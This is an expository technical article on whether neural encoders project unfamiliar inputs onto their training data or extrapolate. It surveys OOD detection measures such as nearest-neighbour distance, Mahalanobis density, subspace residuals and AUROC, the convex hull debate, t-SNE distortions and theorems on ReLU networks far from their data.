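# Do neural encoders map unfamiliar inputs onto their training data, or extrapolate?

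## Encoders, unfamiliar inputs and four possible responses

An encoder is a neural network, or the part of one before its output layer, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the input's representation. Image classifiers and language models both contain encoders, and their outputs depend on the input only through its representation.

An encoder is trained on a finite set of examples, but it produces a vector for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike any in that set. The vector of an unfamiliar input might fall among the vectors of familiar ones, as if the encoder had mapped the new input onto its training data. It might lie far outside them, because the encoder has extended a learned trend beyond the range of its training data. It might also shrink towards zero, or move in a direction that familiar inputs hardly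 use.

### From an image to a prediction

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog.

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels enters the network as 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. These pass through a series of hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, t), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Without a nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a list of constants.

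In a classifier, "representation" usually means the output of the last hidden layer. Papers also call it the features, the embedding or the latent vector, and call the space of these vectors feature space or latent space. The representation typically has far fewer numbers than the input. For example, the radar image classifier in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) has a representation of 256 numbers.

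The rest of the network is the classification head. For each class, it takes a weighted sum of the representation's entries and adds a bias to get a score called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the dog logit is a and the cat logit is b, the probability of "dog" is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. The highest class probability is called the softmax confidence. Because the probabilities of the network's classes always add up to one, none is left for "neither", and the network must split all the probability for the airplane between cat and dog.

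Some encoders are trained without classes. An autoencoder, for example, joins an encoder to a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the input from the representation. Training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The question of where an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs applies to autoencoders as well as to classifiers.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers usually treat training examples as random draws from a probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, called the training distribution. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution, whatever it looks like. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD inputs from outliers, which may be rare draws from the training distribution, such as a dog photographed at an odd angle. A different distribution can also produce an image that looks like a training image.

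The two most important kinds of change are covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as with cartoon cats or noisy photographs of dogs, so a correct answer still exists among the known labels. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) write this as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the distribution of labels given the input, stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to new classes, as the airplane does, so every answer available to the classifier is wrong. Semantic shift also changes P(x), because new classes bring new images with them, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

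The line between a new class and a covariate shift is less firm than the definitions suggest. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier for dogs and vehicles whose boundary may in effect separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then either a new class or an animal of unfamiliar appearance, depending on whether one describes the classifier as recognizing dogs or animals. Papers also differ on whether covariate-shifted inputs, such as a cartoon cat for a classifier trained on cat photos, count as OOD. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, study covariate shift and call the shifted inputs OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, counts them as in-distribution because a classifier ought to handle them.

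Papers define "near" and "far" differently. Li and colleagues call new classes near when they are similar in some way to the training classes and far when they are more distinct. In the benchmark collection *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far datasets also have an obviously different style. By that rule, pictures of clothing count as near to handwritten digits because the two datasets have similar backgrounds. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies the terms to covariate shift, according to how much the input statistics change.

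Mathematical work often uses "far" in yet another sense. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) produces far inputs by multiplying an input by an ever larger number. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the word for unfamiliar image datasets whose pixel values stay within the normal range. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about what networks do "far from the training data" without contradicting each other.

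A classifier can handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Rainey and colleagues ask separately whether an input is an outlier in latent space and whether the classifier still works on it. For example, an encoder may place a cartoon cat in an unusual part of latent space, and the classifier head may still label it correctly.

### Four places where a representation can land

An encoder turns its training inputs into a cloud of vectors, and the question is where the vector of an OOD input lies relative to that cloud. The distance between the raw images does not answer this, since an encoder can erase a large difference between two images or magnify a small one.

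As an invented example, suppose an encoder represents each input with only three numbers. It maps dogs in the training data close to (4, 0.5, 0.05) and cats close to (0.5, 4, 0.05). The first number measures dog-like patterns, the second measures cat-like patterns, and the third hardly varies. The head uses the first number as the dog logit and the second as the cat logit, with biases of zero.

| Input | Representation | Probability of "dog" |
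|---|---|---|
| A familiar dog | (4, 0.5, 0.05) | 97% |
| OOD input, projection | (3.8, 0.6, 0.04) | 96% |
| OOD input, shrinkage | (0.3, 0.2, 0) | 52% |
| OOD input, off-subspace departure | (4, 0.5, 3) | 97% |
| OOD input, extrapolation | (12, 0.5, 0.05) | 99.999% |

**Projection.** The OOD input's representation lands in the region that training representations occupy. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect this in classifiers: training rewards only the features that separate the known classes. An airplane differs from a dog in countless ways, but if none of them helps to tell dogs from cats, the encoder has no incentive to record them. Whatever the airplane happens to share with dogs then decides where it lands. Pearce and colleagues use the name feature overlap for the situation in which an OOD input and a training input arrive at the same point. They note that it is always a risk,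 because a network can send many inputs to one output. (Feature collapse, a related term, refers to the loss of differences during training that produces the overlap.)

In **shrinkage**, the representation becomes small. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its classes. In their account, a unit responds strongly to patterns that match its weights, and an airplane may contain few of them. When the input contributes little, the biases account for most of the output. According to Kang and colleagues, the output then tends towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single prediction for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, the OCS is 70% dog and 30% cat, whatever the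 new image contains.

**Off-subspace departure.** Training representations seldom vary equally in all directions. Most of their variation may lie in a few directions, which span a subspace, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line or a plane. An OOD input can move the representation out of this subspace, as the third number does in the table. This movement may have no effect on the head's output. With two classes and a representation of 256 numbers, the softmax output depends only on the direction along which the gap between the two logits changes, so movement in the 255 directions perpendicular to it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

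In **extrapolation**, the representation continues a learned trend beyond the range seen in training. If the first number in the example rises with the length of the snout, an anteater might push it to 12. ReLU networks are suited to this because they are piecewise linear, meaning that within each of many regions of input space, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the outermost regions have no outer edge, so the same formula applies however far out an input lies in one of them. This linear continuation is accurate only where the true relation is also linear.

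These responses can occur together, in different directions of one representation. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits a representation into a part parallel to the predicted class's weights and a remainder perpendicular to them. An OOD image may be projected onto the class in the first part, where it matches genuine members and so gets a confident prediction, but depart from the class in the remainder, which points in a direction that no genuine member's does.

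Responses can also change from layer to layer. Kang and colleagues explain shrinkage as starting with a departure, in which a representation drifts out of the subspace on which the next layer's weights mainly act. The next layer then passes on less of the representation and outputs a smaller vector. If that layer instead drops the unfamiliar part and leaves the familiar part at its normal size, the same departure ends as projection. Any answer to the report's question therefore applies to a particular layer.

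### Why the answer matters

A driving system or a diagnostic tool should hand a case to a person when the input is unlike anything it was built for. An OOD detector is meant to trigger that step by scoring each input and flagging it if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the representation or the logits, so whether they can work depends on how the encoder responds to the unfamiliar input.

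If an encoder projects unfamiliar inputs completely onto its training data, no score computed from the representation alone can detect them. For example, if an unfamiliar airplane gets the same representation as a dog from the training data, the two also have the same softmax confidence, distance to the nearest training vector and estimated density of training vectors nearby. When the airplanes' vectors only partly overlap with the dogs', some detection is possible, but the overlap limits how accurate any such score can be. Exceeding that limit requires using the input or an earlier layer, or training a different encoder.

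When an encoder extrapolates, an unfamiliar input can be detected from its vector. A vector at (12, 0.5, 0.05) is far from every training vector, so a detector that measures distance will flag it. The softmax may instead become more confident, since a longer vector tends to widen the gap between the logits. Hein and colleagues analyse this danger, but they note that the result for unbounded inputs does not carry over directly to images, because the fixed range of pixel values limits how far an image can be scaled up. A longer vector also does not always raise confidence, since the example classifier would be evenly split at (12, 12, 0.05).

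With shrinkage, the softmax gives some warning, provided the default prediction is cautious. If nearly all the training photographs show dogs, the default is to predict "dog" with high confidence. An off-subspace departure requires a detector that monitors the rarely used directions, because the class probabilities may not change at all. More generally, Pearce and colleagues note that softmax confidence flags an input only if its vector lies closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all training vectors do, whereas a density estimate flags any input whose vector lies outside the training clusters.

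### Three meanings of "projection"

The word has at least three uses in this literature, and they support different conclusions.

In the narrowest sense, mapping an unfamiliar input onto the training data means mapping it to a single training example. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) describes autoencoders that store training images as attractors. If one repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next input, the sequence settles on one stored image. This retrieval from memory usually takes many passes. An encoder that places an airplane among the dogs in one pass may not have matched it to any particular dog.

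In a broader sense, projection means moving an input into the region occupied by the training data as a whole, often pictured as a curved surface (a manifold) inside the larger space. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) connect the two senses. Repeatedly encoding and decoding a point can pull it towards memorised examples or, more generally, towards regions where data are likely, and the paper places autoencoders on a spectrum between memorisation and generalisation. Among the four responses, projection has the broader sense, and the encoder itself moves the input into the region.

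Some detectors perform the same geometric kind of projection as a separate step after encoding. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small autoencoder on the representations of familiar images. The autoencoder moves any new representation towards the surface those images occupy, and the size and direction of that move, called the residual, are used to detect unfamiliar images. The method depends on the encoder not having already done this projection, because if the encoder had placed the airplane on the surface, the residual would be almost zero.

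The remaining use comes from linear algebra, where projection means projection onto a subspace. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) finds the main directions of variation among training representations, keeps the component of each vector along them and treats the remainder as a second, perpendicular component. In the three-number example, projecting onto the first two axes sets the third number to zero. This removes any departure from the subspace but leaves extrapolation within it unchanged. The point (12, 0.5, 0.05) becomes (12, 0.5, 0), which is as far from the training dogs as before, because the subspace extends without limit and the training data fill only a bounded part of it.

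## How the position of a new representation is measured

Projection, shrinkage, off-subspace departure and extrapolation change different properties of a representation, such as its length, its direction and its distance from the training vectors. Each property has its own measure, and a response that changes one measure may leave another unchanged.

A hypothetical encoder with three-dimensional representations shows how the measures differ. Its training inputs form two clusters, centred on (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The head's weights are (1, 0, 0) for the first class and (0, 1, 0) for the second, and its biases are zero, so the first two numbers of a representation are the logits. An input at either centre gets a softmax confidence of 0.982. The table gives the scores for four new points, with the nearest cluster centre standing in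 for each point's nearest training vector.

| Measure | Overlap (3.8, 0.2, 0) | Shrinkage (0.3, 0.2, 0) | Departure (4, 0, 5) | Extrapolation (12, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.973 | 0.525 | 0.982 | 0.999994 |
| Distance to nearest centre | 0.28 | 3.71 | 5 | 8 |
| The same, on unit-length vectors | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Standard deviations from nearest centre | 0.6 | 7.4 | 10 | 16 |
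| Share of squared length in the training subspace | 1 | 1 | 16/41 | 1 |
| Vector length | 3.81 | 0.36 | 6.40 | 12 |
| Inside the convex hull | yes | no | no | no |

As in the earlier example, only the shrunken point loses much softmax confidence.

### Distance to the training vectors

The most direct measure is the Euclidean distance from the new vector z to the nearest training vector. In the example, it is small for the overlapping point and large for the other three. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, changed this measure in two ways. They first divide every vector by its own length, which turns z into a vector u of length one. They then compute

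distance = ‖u − uₖ‖

where uₖ is the k-th nearest of the training vectors and the double bars stand for length. With a k above one, a single stray training vector cannot make an unusual region count as familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

They divide each vector by its length because familiar images tend to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. In their ImageNet experiments, this step lowered the false positive rate by 61.05%. This rate is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

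Scaling vectors to unit length keeps only their direction. (12, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) become the same vector, so the measure cannot detect the extrapolating point. It would also miss a vector that shrank straight towards zero, such as (0.4, 0, 0). The shrunken point in the table scores 0.58 only because it has also turned towards the other class.

In *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) measure both direction and distance from the centre of each class instead of from zero. They draw a cone from the centre towards each training vector, wide enough to include that vector's k-th nearest neighbour by angle. They give the cone an outer limit based on how far familiar vectors inside it lie from the centre. The point (12, 0, 0) is 8 units from the first centre, well beyond any such limit.

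Distances between points also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A cube that holds a new point's ten nearest neighbours needs sides of 0.9958, since 0.9958 to the power 2,048 is about 10/50,000. The neighbourhood therefore spans almost the full range of every coordinate. Real representations do not fill their space so evenly, but irrelevant dimensions may still make distances less informative. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a network to base each class on a subset of its features, the false positive rate on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, fell from 47% to 31%. The training also changed the encoder, so using fewer dimensions may not explain all of the improvement.

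A model can still answer correctly when an input's representation is far from those of its training data. Rainey and colleagues found that, for radar images, whether an input was a nearest-neighbour outlier was a poor guide to accuracy.

### Density under a Gaussian mixture

A density estimate takes the shape of the clusters into account. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the version in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which fits one Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the training representations of each class. Each Gaussian has a mean m and a covariance matrix S, which records how far the class spreads in each direction. The density at a new vector z is

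p(z) = Σ w · exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)ᵈ det S), with D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where the sum runs over the classes, w is the weight of each class and d is the number of entries in z. The score is −log p(z), which is high for unusual vectors.

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations. The extrapolating point, 8 units from the first centre, is therefore 16 standard deviations away. If the clusters had a standard deviation of 0.05 in the third direction, the point (4, 0, 5) would be 100 standard deviations away instead of 10. The measure is thus especially sensitive to movement in directions in which the training vectors vary little.

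The Mahalanobis distance is reliable only if the clusters are roughly Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested their representations and rejected a Gaussian shape for every class at the 5% level. They also note that inverting the covariance matrix S can be numerically unstable. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour can be used to estimate density without assuming a shape. Ghosal and colleagues estimate it as (k − 1)/(N·V), where N is the number of training vectors and V is the volume of a ball around the new representation z that reaches its k-th neighbour.

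Feature collapse defeats both estimates, along with any other score based on high-level representations, as *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes.

### Direction and length

Measuring an off-subspace departure requires a definition of the training subspace. *ViM* (2022), a method for detecting OOD images, takes the perpendicular directions along which the training vectors have the largest total squared length. If these directions, each of length one, are the columns of a matrix P, two measures follow:

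share inside = ‖Pᵀz‖² / ‖z‖²

residual = ‖z − PPᵀz‖

In the example, the subspace is the plane of the first two numbers. The point (4, 0, 5) has a residual of 5 and a squared length of 16 + 25 = 41. The plane's share of that squared length is 16/41, or about 0.39. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) use the square root of this share, which is about 0.62 here. Doubling the vector to (8, 0, 10) would double the residual but leave the share unchanged.

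Neither measure changes when a point moves within the subspace, so the other three points all have a share of 1 and a residual of 0. *ViM* also uses the logits. It treats a rescaled residual as the logit of an extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score. Larger ordinary logits lower this score, which makes extrapolation harder to detect. The point (12, 0, 0), for example, gets a lower score than the centre of a training cluster, so it counts as more familiar.

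The result also depends on where the origin lies. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains, *ViM* moves the origin to the point where the biases drop out of the logits. The example has no biases, so the origin stays at zero. Subtracting the training mean, (2, 2, 0), would instead put both cluster centres on a single line through the new origin. If that line were the subspace, less than 0.1% of the shrunken point's squared length would lie within it, and the point would count as a departure.

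Kang and colleagues instead compute the share for the subspace on which the next layer's weights mainly act. This subspace does not necessarily contain the directions in which the training vectors vary most.

Shrinkage is measured by multiplying each representation by the next layer's weights and averaging the squared length of the result over the out-of-distribution inputs. This average is then divided by the same average for training inputs, so a ratio below one means that the signal has shrunk.

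A vector's length is not enough to identify how the encoder responded to an unfamiliar input. In the example, extrapolation and departure from the training subspace both lengthen the vector, while departure combined with shrinkage can leave its length unchanged. The vector (2.4, 0, 3.2) has a length of 4, like the cluster centres, although 64% of its squared length lies outside the training subspace.

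### AUROC as a summary

Most of these measures give each input a score. Papers usually summarise how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(OOD) > s(familiar)) + ½ P(s(OOD) = s(familiar))

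An AUROC of 100% means the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and 50% is no better than guessing. Below 50%, the score tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, prefer AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. The score must rise with unfamiliarity, so they use the negative of the softmax confidence, the entropy −Σ p log p of the class probabilities, or the distance to the nearest training vector.

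AUROC depends on the distance score as well as the encoder. For one ImageNet classifier, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 84% with nearest-neighbour distance and 55% with Mahalanobis distance on the same four sets of unfamiliar images. On one of these sets, photographs of places, the AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was 42%. A researcher who used only Mahalanobis distance might conclude that the encoder maps unfamiliar images almost completely onto its training data.

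An AUROC of 50% can occur even without any overlap. For example, half of the unfamiliar inputs might land at (0.3, 0.2, 0) and the other half at (12, 0, 0). Softmax confidence would rank nearly all of the first half as more unusual than familiar inputs and the second half as less unusual, giving an AUROC of about 50%, although all of these vectors are far from both clusters. Comparing several measures on the same inputs can reveal such cases. Pearce and colleagues use diagnostic experiments to attribute detection failures to overlap or extrapolation.

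### How different two datasets are

To find out whether a larger shift produces a stronger response, researchers also need to measure how unfamiliar the inputs are. This measure should not depend on the encoder under study. Kang and colleagues use a trained discriminator, a small classifier that tries to tell which of two datasets an image comes from:

1. They pass the training images and the evaluation images through a separate ResNet-18, a standard image network, which was already trained on ImageNet.
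2. They train a linear classifier on the resulting features to separate the two datasets, with equal numbers from each.
3. They average the probability that this classifier gives to "evaluation dataset" over the evaluation images.

The score is 0.5 if the datasets are indistinguishable and the classifier can only guess, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For text, Kang and colleagues use the language model DistilBERT instead.

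A high score does not always mean the task has become harder. Kang and colleagues give the example of an evaluation set containing only training images with one particular feature. The discriminator can recognise the unusual concentration of that feature, but a model trained on the full set should still handle the images well. The score also does not show where the encoder under study places the images.

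### The convex hull dispute

The convex hull of the training vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. A vector z lies inside it if

z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

for some weights a₁ to aₙ that are never negative and add up to one. The overlapping point is inside, for example, because it equals 0.95 · (4, 0, 0) + 0.05 · (0, 4, 0).

Some papers, including *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), define interpolation as making predictions inside the hull and extrapolation as making them outside it. This sense of extrapolation is much broader than the one used for the four responses, since a vector can also leave the hull by shrinking or by moving off the subspace.

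Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, under the broad definition, networks almost always extrapolate, even on ordinary test data. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion points.

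They then ran images through a ResNet-18, which represents each image as 512 numbers, and kept only 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers, chosen at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images from the same dataset. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
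| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These figures are for a network trained on ImageNet. With random weights, the shares for CIFAR and ImageNet were similar (23% and 30% with 20 numbers), so the decline seems to come mainly from the number of dimensions rather than from training.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued in reply that position should not be measured in 512 or even 30 dimensions, because representations vary in far fewer ways than they have entries. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a last hidden layer of 128 numbers. A separate autoencoder compressed these representations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilt them. When he fed the rebuilt versions to the classifier's head, it kept its accuracy with as few as 8 numbers, and sometimes with 4. Almost all test images lay inside the training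 hull when the representations were compressed to 8 numbers or fewer, and about half did with 16.

The two sets of results are compatible, and the disagreement is about which space should define interpolation. If the training data lie on a curve, a new point on the curve between two training points usually lies off the straight line that joins them, so it can be outside the training data's hull in the surrounding space. Balestriero and colleagues found this with artificial data on a one-dimensional curve, where the chance of a new point landing inside the hull depended on the number of dimensions the curve spanned.

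Both studies tested ordinary held-out data, not shifted data, so neither shows where OOD inputs land. Their results do show that hull membership is a limited test. In the full space, nearly all familiar images would fail it along with the unfamiliar ones. In the compressed space, an unfamiliar input could wrongly pass, because an autoencoder trained only on familiar representations may discard the directions in which that input differs.

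Distance from the training data seems more informative than hull membership. In Bonnasse-Gahot's 16-dimensional space, distance to the nearest training image was the more reliable predictor of whether the classifier was right. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation beyond the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extent of that extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

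### Why two-dimensional plots cannot settle the question

Many papers illustrate the position of OOD inputs with a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP plot. These methods keep near neighbours in the original space close together, but they can make distant points look like members of a cluster.

For each point, t-SNE gives every other point an affinity proportional to exp(−distance²/(2σ²)). It adjusts σ separately for each point until the affinities spread over roughly a chosen number of neighbours. For an isolated point, σ grows until that point has neighbours too, so t-SNE has to place it near some of them in the plot.

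Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that in a finished t-SNE plot with many points, the gap between one outlier and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that width is below one), however far away the outlier is in the original data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions of greatest variation, kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary records.

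Clearly separate clusters in a plot are not reliable evidence of strong clusters in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same t-SNE plot as data with strong ones. Their preliminary experiments suggest that UMAP has similar problems. Balestriero and colleagues tested t-SNE and seven other methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the convex hull of the others. The plots from all eight methods wrongly suggested that many corners lay among the rest.

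PCA preserves large distances better, but only along the directions it shows. In the three-number example, a plot of the training subspace leaves out the third number, so it places (4, 0, 5) exactly at the centre of the first cluster.

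## Mathematical results on networks far from their training data

For some networks, proofs show what happens to a representation as the input moves ever further from the training data. Most apply to inputs whose values grow without limit.

### Why the outermost pieces never end

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. For all the inputs that switch on the same units as some input x, each layer is a fixed matrix multiplication plus constants, and the whole chain of layers collapses into one formula:

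f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, and the matrix V and the constants a depend only on which units are on. Hein and colleagues note that convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this property.

Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, because each unit switches where a linear expression crosses zero. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A finite network has finitely many patterns, and therefore finitely many regions.

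As a factor α grows, the scaled input αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. If two points on the ray lie in the same region, so does the stretch between them, so the ray passes through each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and the network applies the same formula from there on.

### Why scaling an input raises confidence

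In that last region, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is row k of V. Let c be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its softmax probability is

P(c) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_k − v_c) · x + a_k − a_c))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each (v_k − v_c) · x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class c approaches 1. The constants matter only at first. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5α − 1, for example, class c has a probability of 38% at α = 1, 98% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20.

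Hein and colleagues proved this in 2018 under three conditions. The inputs must be unbounded, and V must not have two identical rows in any region, because two classes could then stay tied however far the input moves. The result also excludes the rare directions in which two different rows give the same value of v_k · x, so it holds for "almost any" input. The proof does not depend on the training data or the training method. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays the rise in confidence.

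The encoder's representation is also piecewise linear, so in the last region it has the form αu + r for some fixed vectors u and r. If u were zero, the logits would stop changing and the confidence could not approach 1. Under the theorem's conditions, u is therefore nonzero, and the encoder extrapolates because its representation grows without limit.

The softmax function alone does not cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues compared ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₙ‖²), one for each training example xₙ. Far from all the training examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

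### Real images do not grow without limit

Pearce and colleagues object that images, text and audio do not become unfamiliar through magnification, although it is the most obvious way to create an outlier when an input has only two numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one can multiply an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 by at most 1.25, which only makes the same picture brighter. Pearce and colleagues question whether a brightened digit should count as OOD. An airplane shown to a classifier for cats and dogs has pixel values in the same range as the training photographs, so a theorem about ever larger α does not determine where its representation lands.

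Hein and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested what happens within the pixel range. They searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply images of random noise to raise the classifier's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most of the scaled images went outside the pixel range. When the researchers moved the values back into it, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

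This shows that high confidence on meaningless images does not require impossible pixel values, but it provides little information about airplanes. Multiplying uniformly random pixel values by 8.1 and then clipping them to the valid range would set about 88% of them to the maximum, leaving an almost uniformly bright image.

Training can make overconfidence begin further from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly across classes on noise images, including versions altered to provoke high confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and the share of images that were overconfident after being returned to the pixel range fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. A large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies.

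The theorem thus shows that no ordinary training method can guarantee that a ReLU classifier is unsure about every input far from its data, if the inputs are unbounded. This matters most for inputs such as time, which has no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) cites the theorem, which covers ordinary ReLU classifiers, and presents a different model of how the disease develops. That model's predictions reached their limiting form only a few years beyond the time points it had been given, so limiting behaviour can matter at realistic distances from the data.

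### How soon the straight line begins

The argument about regions does not reveal how far out the last one starts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered this for ReLU networks with two layers, trained with squared error. They assumed the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. At a distance t from the origin in direction v, the slope of the output approaches a constant:

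[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β

The constant β depends on the direction and the training data. The slope differs from β by at most a constant divided by t, written O(1/t), so doubling the distance t halves this bound.

Ordinary finite networks with various depths, widths and learning rates behaved similarly in the experiments. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range.

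Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear and the network has learned the right slope. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when, during training, one input was constant or some inputs always had the same sign. A set of training photographs has the same gap if every camel in it stands in a desert, because some combinations of features are missing.

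If the true function curves, the network's straight-line prediction departs from it. Suppose a ReLU network fits x² on the interval from −3 to 3, and its last linear piece joins the correct values at 2.5 and 3. That piece has slope (9 − 6.25) / 0.5 = 5.5, so beyond 3 the network predicts 9 + 5.5(x − 3).

| x | Network's prediction | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 36 | 10.5 |
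| 10 | 47.5 | 100 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 102.5 | 400 | 297.5 |

### What more data changes

More training points between −3 and 3 could make the last piece shorter and steeper. Its slope would approach 6, the slope of x² at x = 3. The prediction at x = 10 would then rise from 47.5 toward 51, still about half the true value of 100.

Rocha and colleagues measured the effect of more data inside the range by fitting x² on this interval with networks that had one hidden layer of twelve ReLU units. Such a network can have at most twelve breakpoints, where its slope changes. Going from 5 to 150 training points reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The improvement came mostly from better placement of the breakpoints. A wider network could have more breakpoints, but its outermost pieces would still be straight.

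Some targets do not have this problem. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that contains zero extrapolates with almost no error, because the function consists of two straight pieces and the data include both. Rocha and colleagues contrast this with a sawtooth of fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the sawtooth exactly, but data from three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven. Correct extrapolation here requires both a network that can represent the target and data that determine all of its pieces.

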